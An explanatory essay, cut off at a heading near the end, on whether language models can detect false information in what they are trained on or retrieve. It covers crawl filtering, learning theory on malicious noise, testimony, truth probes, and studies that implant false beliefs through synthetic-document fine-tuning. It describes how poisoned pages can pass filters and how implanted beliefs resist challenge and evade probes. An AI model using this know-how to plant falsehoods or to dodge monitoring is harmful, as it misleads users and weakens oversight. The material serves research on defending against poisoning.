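# Whether AI systems can tell true from false in what they are fed, and who screens it

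## How text reaches an answer

A language model is a computer program that has learned to predict the next piece of text from a very large collection of text, called its corpus. Companies build chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini out of language models, and many people now ask these chatbots questions they would once have typed into a search engine. The answers depend on text that other people wrote. A large part of a typical corpus comes from the public web, and many chatbots also search the web after receiving a question and answer from the pages they find. Anyone can publish a web page, so anyone can try to get a false sentence into an answer.

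False information is usually called misinformation, or disinformation when someone spreads it to deceive. Poisoning means placing text where a model will train on it or retrieve it, in order to change the model's output. The text is usually false, but a large number of true but one-sided pages could have the same effect.

Suppose a road bridge opened in 1932, but a web page says it opened in 1923. What has to happen before a chatbot repeats the error to somebody?

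### What prediction rewards

The first and largest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the text of its corpus. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine these probabilities) to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The penalty at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual token, and training reduces the average penalty over the corpus. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) describes the result as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens. The model uses this distribution both to predict text and to write it.

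The penalty has no term for truth. Say the corpus holds a hundred sentences about the bridge's opening, of which ninety give 1932 and ten give 1923, and nothing in the surrounding words hints at which year is coming. If the model gives probability q to 1932 and the rest to 1923, its average penalty on the year is

−0.9 ln q − 0.1 ln(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = 0.9, where it comes to about 0.33. A model that put 99% on the true year would do worse, at about 0.47, and further training would push it back towards 90%. If the false sentences outnumbered the true ones, the same arithmetic would favour 1923. Prediction therefore rewards whatever people often write. It rewards truth only as far as people write the truth more often than any particular falsehood, which on most subjects they probably do.

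In practice, the surrounding words give hints. If the wrong year appears mostly on hobby forums and the right one in engineering histories, a good predictor will produce a different year in each setting. The weights can hold both years, each tied to a kind of text, and the year a user gets may depend on how they phrase the question.

According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), large training corpora contain many factual errors, and a pretrained model may reproduce them. The paper calls this problem "garbage in, garbage out."

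### From the web page to the weights

Before the page can affect training, it has to be saved by a crawler, a program that visits web pages and copies them. The largest free archive of these copies belongs to Common Crawl, a small Californian nonprofit. Baack (2024) interviewed its director and its main crawl engineer for *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*. He reports that more than 80% of the tokens in GPT-3, the model behind the first ChatGPT, came from Common Crawl, although several of the biggest companies also run their own crawlers. Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl collected 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts in two weeks (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026, *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*).

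No staff of editors could read that much, and Common Crawl does not want one to. Its director told Baack that "it's sort of up to the downstream user to do content classification", since a researcher who wants to measure hate speech, for example, needs the hateful pages left in. The crawler instead ranks each domain by harmonic centrality, a score that rises with the number of other domains that link to it, directly or through a chain, and takes more pages from domains that score higher. Because the score applies to the whole domain, a page about the bridge has a much better chance of being collected from a well-linked site than from a new site with no links, where the crawler will probably miss it.

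Staff do intervene manually against one kind of junk, the networks of interlinked spam pages in which a crawler can get stuck. Publishers can also block the crawler, and Baack found that a growing number do, including the New York Times. This probably removes edited articles from the collected text, while whoever planted 1923 has every reason to let the crawler in.

Developers filter the raw crawl before training on it, or use a version that someone else has filtered, such as C4 or FineWeb, both named in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025). Leading companies mostly keep their recipes private. *Olmo 3* (2025), by Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, gives the full recipe for a family of open models they built at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory. They began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl. They used a blocklist of addresses to remove spam and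 adult sites, and further rules to remove pages that were too short, too long, too repetitive, too full of symbols or not in English, along with pages that contained common spam phrases. That left 38.8 billion documents, and removing duplicates reduced the number to 9.7 billion.

An ordinary page in clean English that gives the 1923 date would pass all of those rules, because none of them checks a claim against anything else. Deduplication helps somewhat. If somebody pastes the same false page onto ten thousand sites, the exact-match step keeps one copy, but deduplication is less effective against ten thousand reworded pages. The step for near-duplicates keeps the page with the latest crawl date from each cluster of almost identical pages. If a forger copies a good history of the bridge and changes one year, and the crawler reaches the copy after the original, then read plainly, that rule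 would keep the forgery and discard the original.

Ettinger and colleagues then scored the surviving pages for quality with a small classifier, a program that sorts texts by their resemblance to examples. The good examples were mostly chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations. Within each topic, the developers could drop the lowest-scoring pages and repeat the highest-scoring ones up to seven times. Because people choose the examples, the filter reflects their preference, in this case for clear explanatory prose. A false page written that way might be repeated several times. Researchers have measured how much planted text survives filters of this kind.

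The final pretraining mix contained 5.93 trillion tokens, 76% of them from Common Crawl and 0.04% from Wikipedia and Wikibooks. In a mix that large, one page will hardly change what a model predicts about a subject that thousands of pages cover. Kalai and colleagues remark that large models seldom err on facts that the corpus repeats often, such as Einstein's birthday. But if only five pages give the opening year of an obscure bridge, and three of them give the same wrong year, the wrong year is the better prediction.

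A shorter round of training followed, on 100 billion tokens, and 5.9% of that mix was question-and-answer flashcards that the developers had generated from the discussion site Reddit. So a false sentence can also reach the model rewritten as a question with a wrong answer.

At this point the model can continue a text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training teaches it an assistant's manner and limits. Olmo 3 was trained first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a reward signal makes high-scoring ones more likely. Training on example answers is a form of fine-tuning, which means further training an existing model on a chosen set of texts.

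Post-training lets developers directly favour true statements over frequent ones, and it helps somewhat. *TruthfulQA* (2021), an early test of whether models repeat human falsehoods, called these repetitions "imitative falsehoods" and said they were unlikely to disappear as models grew. Kalai and colleagues cite later work in which post-training, rather than size, reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

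Training examples may cover famous falsehoods, but nobody is likely to write one about the year a particular bridge opened. The people who write the examples can also make mistakes or have an interest in the answer. The rewards used in training can do harm too. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that human raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. A rater who has never heard of the bridge may well prefer "It opened in 1923" to "Sources disagree about the year".

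### From a search result to the answer

The other route, retrieval, is much shorter and does not change the model's weights. When a user asks a question, the chatbot turns it into a search, a search engine ranks the matching pages, and software copies passages from the top few into the model's input. The model then answers by continuing the text in front of it, as it always does. If that text includes the sentence "The bridge opened in 1923", then 1923 becomes a much more likely continuation, perhaps even where the weights alone would have produced 1932.

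The false page gets in here because it ranks high in the search results, and a high rank may be easy to get on a subject that few pages cover. The search engine may rank the page lower, or the chatbot's operator may have put the site on a blocklist. A second page in the results may give 1932, and the model may have learned the right year well enough in training that the false page doesn't change its answer. If the chatbot shows its sources, the reader has a last chance to catch the error, but few people click on them.

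Text can reach an answer faster through search than through pretraining. A page published in the morning could shape an answer by the afternoon, as soon as a search engine has indexed it. Olmo 3 was released in late 2025, but the newest web pages in its pretraining corpus came from crawls that ended on 31 December 2024.

They differ more in how anyone can undo the damage. Once the operator learns of the false page, it can block the site, and the next search will return other pages. Blocking copies on other sites would be tedious, but each block takes little work and takes effect at once.

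The weights contain no entry for the bridge that an engineer could block or correct. Training spread the influence of that one sentence thinly over numbers that the model also uses for grammar, chemistry and everything else. Deleting the page from the corpus afterwards helps only models trained later. Ettinger and colleagues put the time for their 32-billion-parameter model, from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished version, at about 56 days on 1,024 specialised processors, or $2.75 million at market rates. (Parameters are roughly the same as weights.) That model is small by the standards of 2026, when the largest open one has 2.8 trillion parameters. No developer will repeat such a run to correct one date. It is cheaper to fine-tune the model on the correct year, or to have the chatbot retrieve an accurate page, though the model may still answer from its weights. Either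 method may hide the error without removing it, and the model could still answer 1923 when the question is worded differently.

### Inventions, mistakes and lies

A chatbot can also give a wrong year that no page ever contained. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such inventions hallucinations, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining would produce them even from a corpus without errors. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out the ones that rarely appear in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should be expected to invent at least 20% of the birthdays it gives. Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training fails to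 fix this because most of the tests developers use to judge models give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model can expect a higher score if it guesses.

The false year 1923 might have got onto the web through an honest mistake, such as a local historian swapping two digits in a blog post. It might also be disinformation, if somebody at the town hall put it on forty websites to make the bridge seem older than the one upriver, which opened in 1925. A user who reads "The bridge opened in 1923" cannot tell whether the model made the year up, copied the historian or copied the town hall.

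Invented and repeated errors still call for different remedies. Inventions tend to vary from one attempt to the next, as the three birthdays did, and researchers use that inconsistency to detect them. A wrong year that the model learned from many pages, or reads on a page it has been given, is likely to come out the same every time, so this method would probably miss it. Rewarding the model for admitting ignorance would not help much either, because a model that repeats 1923 from forty websites has plenty of evidence, all of it bad.

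The historian may correct the post when a reader writes in, and other people who get the year wrong will mostly give different years. But the town hall wants every page to give the same wrong year, and if a filter removes its pages, it can rewrite them until they pass.

An AI system can invent a false answer without taking in any false text. Mistakes and lies start with a false sentence that a person wrote, and they reach the answer if nothing stops them on the way. Can the system detect that 1923 is wrong when it has little besides text to go on? Where it can't, who screens the text before the system takes it in?

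## Whether truth can be read off text alone

A sceptical argument with three premises suggests that a system with only text to go on could never detect the wrong year by itself, however clever it was.

1. The system's only evidence is text.
2. For any body of true text, someone with enough access could supply an equally coherent body of text that contains a falsehood.
3. The same learner, given the same text, gives the same answers.

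If all three hold, no learner can tell true from false without assuming something about where its text comes from. A learner here is any procedure that turns text into answers, so the argument covers language models and whatever replaces them. A body of text is coherent if its documents agree with one another and everything they describe could have happened together.

### Two machines, two libraries

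Suppose somebody builds two identical machines and gives each a library about a bridge and its town. The first library is accurate and holds the council minutes, a newspaper report of the opening in 1932, the chief engineer's memoirs and a few hundred later books. The second is the same except that a forger has moved the opening to 1923. The forger has redated the minutes, added the ceremony to the newspaper for that year and changed the memoirs so that the engineer is nine years younger when the bridge is finished.

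When asked for the date, the first machine answers 1932 and the second answers 1923, and each can cite dozens of documents. However long the second machine searches its library for contradictions, it won't find any, because the forger already found and removed them.

Making the second machine less ready to accept the date would not solve the problem. There could be another town where the bridge really did open in 1923, and where honest clerks and reporters happened to write the second library word for word. A third machine of the same design, given that library, would correctly answer 1923. The second machine has the same design and the same text, so it has to give the same answer. If the builders changed the design to make the second machine less ready to accept the date, the third would be less ready to accept it too, even though the date is true in its town. Chatbots choose their words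 partly at random, but premise 3 still holds if "the same answers" means the same answers with the same probabilities. A machine that chose between the two years by coin toss would be wrong half the time in both towns.

The first machine does give the right year, which is consistent with the conclusion. Its success depends on how its library was written, and it cannot establish that by reading. A certificate of authenticity in the library wouldn't help, since the forger can write one too.

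People who plant false text can rarely replace everything an AI system is fed. Usually they can only add to it, so some documents give a date as 1932 and others as 1923. This conflict is a sign that something is wrong, and the important question is then how much false text the system can take in before it accepts the wrong date.

### How much false text a learner can tolerate

In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced what became the standard mathematical model of learning from examples. The learner receives examples labeled yes or no and must find a rule that labels nearly all new examples correctly. *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions* (Valiant, 1985) added malicious errors to the model. Each example now has a fixed probability of coming from an adversary who has unlimited computing power, knows the true rule and can inspect the learner's internal state. Valiant suspected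 that learning under these conditions was "only feasible with very low error rates".

Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved a version of this. If the learner must be wrong less than a fraction e of the time, the corrupted share of its examples has to stay below

e / (1 + e)

For a target error of 5% the limit is 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%. For 10% it is about 9.1%. Above the limit no learner can guarantee the target, no matter how many examples it sees or how long it computes.

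The proof is the two-libraries argument with proportions added. Say a learner has to find out which of a county's four bridges will bear a lorry. Central will and the old footbridge won't. Either Abbey will and Mill won't, or the other way round. Among honest reports of strong bridges, 95% concern Central and 5% concern whichever of the other two is strong. Now let one report in every 21 be a lie:

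| Out of 21 reports that a bridge is strong | Central | Abbey | Mill |
|---|---|---|---|
| If Abbey is the strong one | 19, true | 1, true | 1, false |
| If Mill is the strong one | 19, true | 1, false | 1, true |

The learner receives the same 21 reports in both cases. The adversary does the same with reports of weak bridges, so those don't help the learner either. Whichever bridge the learner picks, it will be wrong in one of the two possible counties, and the bridge it gets wrong accounts for 5% of the honest reports. One lie in 21 reports, or 4.8%, is enough to cause this error.

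The theorem requires only that two candidate rules exist which agree on one yes and one no and disagree in both directions elsewhere. Keeping the corrupted share under 4.8% does not ensure success. Kearns and Li showed that, given enough examples, a learner will reach the target if it picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest of them and the corrupted share is under e/4, or 1.25% here, although finding that rule could take impractically long. The theorem also concerns yes-or-no rules and the worst possible mix of examples, neither of which describes a chatbot's subject matter, so it does not establish that a chatbot would be safe with 4% false text in its corpus or fail with 6%.

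How much error a learner can tolerate depends heavily on whether the errors are malicious. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) contrasts malicious errors with a benign kind, in which each label flips at random with some probability below one half. Kearns and Li cite earlier work by Dana Angluin and Philip Laird, who found that learners can cope with random flips at any rate below one half for some quite rich families of rules. So a learner could tolerate random mistakes from many careless historians and still fail because of a much smaller number of malicious pages from the town hall.

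The bound also concerns the learner's average error, whereas the town hall wants one wrong answer to one question. If a corpus discusses a hundred bridges equally, a liar who can corrupt 0.5% of it can concentrate on a single bridge and corrupt half of the material about it. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, worked out how this affects a learner when the adversary knows the question in advance. Let η be the corrupted share of all the examples, and d the number of separate facts the learner has to pick up one by one (roughly the VC dimension). If some rule fits the honest data perfectly, the best achievable error grows in proportion to dη. If no rule does, the best achievable error above the unavoidable minimum grows with the square root of dη, which is worse. With a hundred facts and one corrupted example in ten thousand, the square root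 is 0.1, so the learner could be wrong in roughly an extra 10% of cases, ignoring constants.

Randomness helps a learner resist planted examples. When the honest evidence on a question is nearly balanced, an adversary can plant a few examples and make a learner that always follows the majority wrong almost every time. The square-root result holds for learners that choose partly at random, even if the adversary can see the random numbers.

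When half or more of the data is false, no learner can pick out the right answer from the data alone, as Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant acknowledge in *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016). For example, if the false half is a shifted copy of the true half, nothing in the data distinguishes them. The paper shows that in many statistical problems a learner can still produce a short list of answers, at least one of which is close to right. A small set of verified examples can then pick the right entry, and the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) adds that earlier methods produced imprecise lists, so even the correct entry could be some way off. For the bridge, the list would be 1923 and 1932, and checking the date cut into the parapet would settle it, unless someone had recut the stone.

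Each of these results avoids the sceptical argument by assuming something about where the text came from. Kearns and Li's learner works only if the share of lies stays below a limit, and Charikar and colleagues' method requires that some fraction of the data be honest and that somebody has checked a few examples.

### Counting sources

People who can't check a fact themselves usually look for a second source, and perhaps a third. The mathematics behind this habit goes back to a theorem about juries that the French philosopher the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives it in modern form. If several people vote on a question with two possible answers, and each has the same probability of being right, greater than one half and independent of whether the others are right, then the majority's chance of being right rises toward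 certainty as the group grows.

The majority answer of several independent sources can be much more reliable than a single source. If eleven independent sources are each right 70% of the time, the majority will be right in about 92% of cases. But if eight of the eleven copied their answer from one place, those eight are a majority by themselves, so the majority is right only when that place is right, which is 70% of the time. Six copies would have the same effect, and even with five the majority is right in only about 73% of cases.

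A machine that reads the same claim on eleven websites, worded differently on each, may have no way to determine whether the sources are independent. Sources can be dependent without having copied from one another. According to the Stanford entry, people who never communicate can still make the same mistakes because they relied on the same evidence. For example, two historians who have never met will both write 1923 if they used the same misdated minutes. Some programs try to infer such dependence from patterns of shared errors, but they need assumptions of their own.

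The other premise can fail too. If the eleven sources are each right only 30% of the time, the majority is right in about 8% of cases, and adding more sources lowers that figure. Few sources are that unreliable in general, but many may be on a particular question about which somebody has deliberately spread falsehoods. The Stanford entry describes a tension between the two premises. Independence is plausible only if the votes are considered with all the shared influences held fixed, including any misleading evidence. But when the evidence is misleading, as in a trial where lying witnesses seem honest, the voters are probably wrong more often than right.

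Dietrich and Spiekermann (2010) call the independence premise "notoriously violated" and prove a more modest theorem from premises they find easier to defend. In their version, large crowds do better than small groups but are still fallible. This seems about right for websites, where a second source is worth having but a five-hundredth may add almost nothing.

### Lies that do not fit

The obvious objection to premise 2 is that the forger's task in the example of the two libraries is too easy. To move the bridge's opening to 1923, the forger also has to deal with the ferry company's accounts, which show passengers crossing until 1932, and with the town upriver, which advertised its 1925 bridge as the first on the river. There may be a photograph from 1928 with no bridge in it. Every correction conflicts with some other record, and the forger doesn't control all the archives.

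Charikar and colleagues give a similar intuition for numerical data. False data that resembles the genuine data can shift the result only slightly, and if it differs enough to shift the result a lot, a program can separate it into its own cluster.

The objection works best for claims with many connections to other facts. Someone who wanted to move the end of the Second World War by nine years would have to rewrite most of the history of the twentieth century. The objection is much weaker for the opening year of an obscure bridge, where only five pages mention the date and the ferry accounts may never have reached the web. Strictly, premise 2 also survives, because it concerns what someone with enough access could do, while the objection concerns how much work it would take. For a famous event, that is probably more work than anyone could do.

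Even when a lie conflicts with other text, the learner has to use that conflict. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tests whether training by prediction does this. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its corpus would give the correct solution exactly 50% of the total probability assigned to it and to every wrong solution the error-generating program could have written. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59.0%. When all the errors followed one consistent false rule, a model of the same size gave it 48.8%, and Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50% to the false solutions being slightly shorter. Models of up to about 3 billion parameters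 gave similar results, with 54.5–56.8% against random errors and roughly 50% against a consistent rule.

The models preferred the false rule's answers when that rule was more common than the true one. When the false rule appeared in 60% of the texts, they preferred its answer in 72% of direct comparisons, and when it appeared in 80%, they preferred its answer in 90%. Krestnikov also altered Wikipedia paragraphs, replacing every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo". Models trained on an even mix of original and altered paragraphs showed no preference for the originals.

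This is one researcher's preprint, and he has withdrawn several claims from its first version because better controls overturned them. He makes no claims about commercial models. The models did favour the truth over one consistent false rule, which changed only the first multiplication in each problem, and he has no explanation for this. The conditions were also unusually favourable to the false systems, since the models read nothing else that could contradict them. A corpus that put Japan in place of France would normally also contain maps, train timetables and French text that conflicted with the change. Still, the results fit the suspicion that prediction penalises errors for being unpredictable, and a consistent set of falsehoods is quite predictable. Other researchers have implanted false beliefs in much larger models already trained on much other information about the world, which is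 a fairer test of how much that information helps.

### Claims that need no trusted source

Premise 1 is untrue of many systems. If every book in the library gives 17 × 23 as 381, a machine with a calculator can still find that it is 391. A proof-checking program can check a mathematical proof line by line, and a system that can run code can test a claim that the code sorts a list correctly. Premise 2 is also doubtful in arithmetic, because the false product contradicts rules of multiplication that the same library presumably contains.

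In Krestnikov's experiment, SymPy, a standard computer algebra program, generated and verified the problems on its own. Models trained on those same problems did not favor the true solutions over the consistently false ones. Training by prediction alone did not give them SymPy's ability to tell the two apart. A developer who wants a model to get arithmetic right should probably give it a calculator, or reward it for answers that a program has verified.

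However, calculation only establishes what follows from its inputs. A calculator can confirm that a bridge that opened in 1932 was 94 years old in 2026, but it cannot check whether the bridge opened in 1932 or 1923. A proof can be valid but start from the wrong assumptions. Running code on a thousand inputs does not establish what it will do on the next one.

Measurement can reveal more than text alone because it brings in evidence from outside the library. A satellite image can show whether the bridge is standing today, and a chemical test of its steel might narrow down the decade in which it was made. Somebody could still tamper with a reading on its way from the instrument to the machine, so the machine now relies on an assumption about the instrument, which can be a much better assumption than one about the public web.

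The sceptical argument therefore does not apply, at least in part, to mathematics, software and much of the present physical world. It does apply to most of history, people's motives and what a minister said in a closed meeting, and propaganda is largely about subjects like these.

For subjects without such a check, training a detector on text known to be true may not enable it to flag false statements. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) studied an idealised detector that reads an endless series of true statements and must eventually decide whether a given model produces anything false. They proved that this is impossible for most collections of possible worlds, even with unlimited computing power and no errors in the training text.

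Suppose, for example, that a model claims every bridge on an endless list is safe, and the detector receives only true reports of safe bridges, never reports of unsafe ones. However many reports it receives, it can't determine whether all the bridges are safe or only those reported so far.

Karbasi and colleagues show that a detector can always succeed eventually if it also receives false statements labeled as false. Kearns and Li had found a similar benefit from negative examples for learners facing malicious errors. For simple rules that join up to n yes-or-no features with "and", a learner that sees only positive examples can tolerate a corrupted share of less than e/(n − 1), where e is the target error. With 21 features and a target error of 5%, the limit is 0.25%, compared with 4.8% when the learner also sees negative examples. If experts supply the labels, the detector depends on their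 judgment.

### Taking people's word

Most people have never checked the opening year of a bridge either, but have read it somewhere. Philosophers call this testimony, meaning any case in which somebody asserts something to an audience, and they have argued since at least the eighteenth century about why anyone is entitled to believe it. *Testimony* (Gelfert, 2018) reports that most of them agree it is an important source of knowledge. The Scottish philosopher David Hume wrote that there is "no species of reasoning more common, more useful". If the sceptical argument showed that machines know nothing from text, it would also seem to show that people know very little history.

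*Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006) presents the central dispute as whether testimony has its own authority or derives it from perception, memory and inference. Reductionists hold that its authority is derived. *Humeanism and the epistemology of testimony* (O'Brien, 2020) describes how this view became synonymous with Hume. On the usual reading of Hume, people trust reports because they have found that reports tend to match what they see for themselves. Someone who holds this view rejects premise 1, because a person who has followed directions to a bridge and found it there has more than text to go on. A model trained only on text has had no such experience, although one that can run code or use a camera could acquire a little.

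The Australian philosopher C. A. J. Coady reads Hume as claiming that trust in testimony as a whole rests on first-hand checking. Coady objected that nobody has personally verified more than a small fraction of what they believe on others' word. Much of the supposedly common experience that reports are reliable is itself something people have been told. If Coady is right, people are closer than they like to think to the position of a system that has only text to go on.

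Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary, thought that people are entitled to trust what others tell them unless they have a reason not to. This view is compatible with all three premises. It is also compatible with the conclusion, because a general presumption that speakers are honest is an assumption about where text comes from. Reid would deny that there is anything wrong with making that assumption. It justifies believing the many everyday claims that nobody has a motive to falsify, which included the bridge's opening year until the town hall had a stake in the date.

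Rebus Community's open textbook *Social Epistemology* gives a reductionist defence of trusting what people say. Experience suggests that people generally say things only when they have some evidence for them. So if someone says that a bridge opened in 1932, this is evidence that they have evidence, and therefore some evidence that the bridge opened in 1932. The assumption that speakers have evidence is plausible for neighbours and most newspapers, but it fails for someone who fills forty websites with a date so that a machine will pick it up. A machine that applies the norms of ordinary conversation will treat both kinds of source as equally good evidence.

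A general willingness to trust doesn't help someone choose between two sources that disagree. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the American philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson could reasonably choose between two experts without understanding the subject. He considered the experts' arguments, the number of other experts on each side, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records. He was wary of relying on numbers because followers who would repeat whatever a guru said add no further evidence, which is much the same reason that Condorcet's theorem doesn't apply to copied sources.

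An AI system receives most of these clues as more text, and a forger can invent a credential or a crowd of supporters about as easily as a date. A track record is harder to fake, at least where the system or its operator can check past claims directly, as with an astronomer who predicts eclipses. Goldman's approach therefore helps most in disputes where one side has already made claims that outsiders could test. Anyone using it must still assume that a source that was right about testable claims is also honest about the rest, and a patient liar can report every eclipse correctly and lie only about something that can't be checked.

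## What a model comes to believe from false documents

A commercial chatbot might be harder to fool than Krestnikov's small models, because its training has already covered ferries, steel and the 1930s before anyone trains it on a false opening date for a bridge. Researchers test this by further training a model that already has broad knowledge on documents that assert something false, then checking what it believes.

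A model that says a bridge opened in 1923 may only be reproducing a sentence, so "believes" needs a definition. The usual measure is the belief rate, the share of test questions that a model answers as if a given claim were true. A model that answers thirteen of twenty questions about the bridge's age as if it opened in 1923 has a belief rate of 65%. *Believe It or Not*, an October 2025 paper by Slocum, Minder and colleagues, sets a stricter standard. A model that deeply believes the date would also use it in tasks that involve it only indirectly, such as estimating how many lorries had crossed by 1930. It would keep to the date when challenged or told to think again, and its internal representation of the claim would resemble those of known truths.

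The internal test matters because a model that only pretends to hold a belief could pass the others, but it does not settle whether the model really holds it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that researchers check an implanted belief with the same methods as any other belief, so implanting one doesn't give them a known case to test those methods on. *Did you lie?* (2026) surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to lie, and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

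### How a truth probe works

When a model reads a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A truth probe is a small program that tries to tell from these numbers whether the sentence is true. To build one, a researcher feeds the model some sentences known to be true ("Ajmer is in India") and some known to be false ("41 is smaller than 40"), and records the activations. The simplest probe averages each group and subtracts one average from the other:

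θ = (average for true sentences) − (average for false sentences)

The result θ is a direction in the space of activations. For a new sentence, the probe measures how far its activations x lie along that direction, starting from the midpoint between the two averages, and converts the result into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ·x))

Suppose each sentence produced only two activations, and these averaged (3, 1) for true sentences and (1, 1) for false ones. Then θ is (2, 0), and the second activation doesn't affect the score because its average is the same for both groups. A new sentence at (2.8, 5) scores 0.83, and one at (1.1, 0) scores 0.14.

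Collin Burns and colleagues published an early method of this kind in 2022, and Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell published another in 2023. Surprisingly, a single direction in a model's activations separated true statements from false ones across subjects, with "2 + 2 = 4" on one side and "The capital city of France is Rome" on the other. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* repeated the test on an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. A probe built from sentences about Spanish vocabulary averaged 93.5% accuracy on other kinds of sentence. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark had also shown that pushing a model's activations along the direction changed which statements the model treated as true.

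But a probe built this way may detect what people commonly say rather than what is true. The true sentences in its training set are mostly things many people have written, whereas few people have written that Rome is the capital of France. To tell which one the probe detects, a researcher needs sentences that are true but rarely written, or false but often written. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight published probes on three collections in which truth ran opposite to some other property. Many of the probes tracked the other property, such as how likely the response was or whether it complied with an instruction. Many also failed when the model was playing a character with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist.

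*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) offers a reason why a program that only predicts text would have a truth direction. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. A model that has read two correct dates on a page can predict the third better if it keeps track of how accurate the page has been so far. Small models trained on text with this pattern did develop a truth direction. If this explanation is right, the direction reflects whether a claim appears among true or false statements, and a model might well place a false date on the true side if a town hall published it among forty accurate ones.

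Later papers differ on how reliable probes are. They often report AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random true sentence above a random false one, where 0.5 is guesswork. In *Social Priors* (2026), a direction fitted once to the Chinese open model Qwen3-32B reached 0.94 to 1.00 in the 15 models studied, and it also worked on negated sentences. But when the threshold was set to accept only 1% of false statements, the probe accepted only half of the true ones in the median model. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.98 on familiar test questions, but they fell steadily as the wording moved away from what the model had probably seen in training, even for questions the model still answered correctly. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that some models have no consistent truth direction, and that whether a model has one depends on how capable it is.

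A probe that classifies statements only as true or false also can't show when a model doesn't know. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore adds a third class for statements on which the model has too little support either way. For most models, the opening year of an obscure bridge presumably belongs in this class. A probe's result is a useful check on what a model says, but it probably shouldn't outweigh a large body of contrary behaviour.

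### Implanting a false fact

The standard method is synthetic-document fine-tuning. Slocum and colleagues first wrote a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the false claim is true. They then used a language model to propose kinds of document that might exist in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and to write and revise about 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. Generating a set cost between $16 and $80, depending on the model used. The researchers mixed these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture.

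The experiments fine-tuned models on 24 false claims, one at a time. One claim was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The model fine-tuned on it used 450°F when asked to write software for a smart oven, and the claim affected its answers about safety in commercial bakeries. For most of the claims, the models kept to the falsehood even when a prompt told them they had just been "finetuned on something false" and should answer from first principles. They also kept to it through four rounds of argument with a second model that pointed out contradictions, and often argued back with details from the invented world.

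Longer reasoning also made almost no difference when six of the claims were implanted in Qwen3-32B, which can reason at length before it answers. The model switched between the false claim and the true one partway through its reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer. In one transcript, it wrote that 350°F was the common advice but still settled on 450°F.

The method worked less well on claims that contradict basic science or history. A model trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance used that law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text that stated it. Ordinary truth probes classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. To build a harsher probe, Slocum and colleagues then implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and searched for any single direction that separated the false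 ones from genuine knowledge.

| Kind of false claim | Example | Did the harsher probe detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |
| Technical and plausible | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Yes |
| Event the model could have read about | A golfer turned down a move to a rival league in 2022 | In 2 of 5 cases |
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No |

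Even when the probe detects a false claim, the model may still believe it. The synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and the probe may have relied on quirks like that. The bottom rows of the table are more worrying to anyone concerned about propaganda, which tends to describe plausible recent events.

Slocum and colleagues also tested whether models weigh their sources during training. They rewrote the documents so that the people and institutions in them were famous and credible, invented, or missing altogether, and this made no difference to how strongly the model took up the claim. Stating the claim directly and keeping the documents consistent with one another mattered much more than making them look realistic. Paraphrases of a single description taught the model to answer direct questions about the claim, but the model used it in its wider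 reasoning only after training on many different kinds of document.

False documents may also disturb what a model knows about other things. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* measured the gap between a probe's average scores for plainly true and plainly false statements. In an 8-billion-parameter model the gap was 0.88, and training on a false claim narrowed it by an average of 0.15 across the three claims tested. Training on flight-booking dialogues left the gap unchanged, but training on correct mathematics narrowed it by 0.13, so much of the narrowing may come from an abrupt change of subject.

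### Warnings, and reading without training

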